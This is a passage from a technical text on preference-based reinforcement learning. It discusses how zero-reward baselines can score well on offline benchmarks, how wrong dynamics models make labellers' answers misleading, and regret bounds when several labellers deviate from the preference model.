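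However, high scores on these benchmarks don't always come from the labels. On an object-pushing task, a learner given zero reward everywhere scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1, because planning from fixed data already favours behaviour that resembles the data. On a sweeping task, the zero-reward learner scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

Yang and colleagues also prove an error bound with two parts. One comes from the limited transition data, and the other is of order √(κD log|R|/(K(1 − γ))) after K queries, where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes the learner draws its pairs from two chosen policies, but the tested version selects them from the dataset, so the theorem does not directly explain the results.

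### When a wrong model spoils a query

A labeller's answer is valid evidence about the weights even if a faulty simulator produced the two trajectories, because the learner computes the difference vector from the same trajectories the labeller compares. But the answer may be useless if those trajectories could never occur, and a learner whose model wrongly rules out a state will never ask about that state.

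People may also be unable to judge artificial trajectories. Wang and colleagues give random pixels as an extreme example, and therefore require every trajectory in a query to come from the real environment. Pace and colleagues see an advantage in simulated trajectories, because experts can answer queries about them without access to real patients' records.

Answers can mislead the learner when the labeller judges a plan by its actual consequences and the learner has predicted them wrongly. Suppose the learner in the running example describes the plans (1,0) and (0,0) instead of showing their results. The labeller knows that the controls stick, so that action 1 at the first step forces action 1 at the second, and therefore compares (1,1) with (0,0). If the learner doesn't know this, it records the difference vector as (1,0), and its estimate of θ₁ approaches 1.4 instead of 1. More answers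 reduce the estimate's uncertainty without correcting this error. The same can happen with short clips if the labeller considers what would come next.

### When labellers deviate from the preference model

Bad labels can also affect what the learner learns about the dynamics, because they influence which policies it runs. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner with M labellers, who all compare its trajectory in each of K episodes with one from a fixed reference policy. Each labeller's answer probabilities may deviate from the preference model by a total of at most ω over all episodes. Regret here is the learner's total shortfall in the probability of beating the reference.

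The learner gives less weight to observations about which it was very uncertain when fitting both the preferences and the transitions. Shi and colleagues give its regret as √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors, and show that no method can do better than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. Treating all answers as if they followed the model can lead to regret as high as ω√K. With K = 10,000 episodes, M = 4 labellers and ω = 10, √(K/M) + ω is 60 and ω√K is 1,000.

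When the dynamics are unknown, adding labellers cannot reduce the regret indefinitely. Shi and colleagues mention further terms for learning the transitions, and at least one term of order √K is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, if two actions lead to a good outcome with probabilities that differ by about 1/√K, the learner needs on the order of K episodes to tell which action is better, even if it already knows exactly how much the labellers like each outcome.
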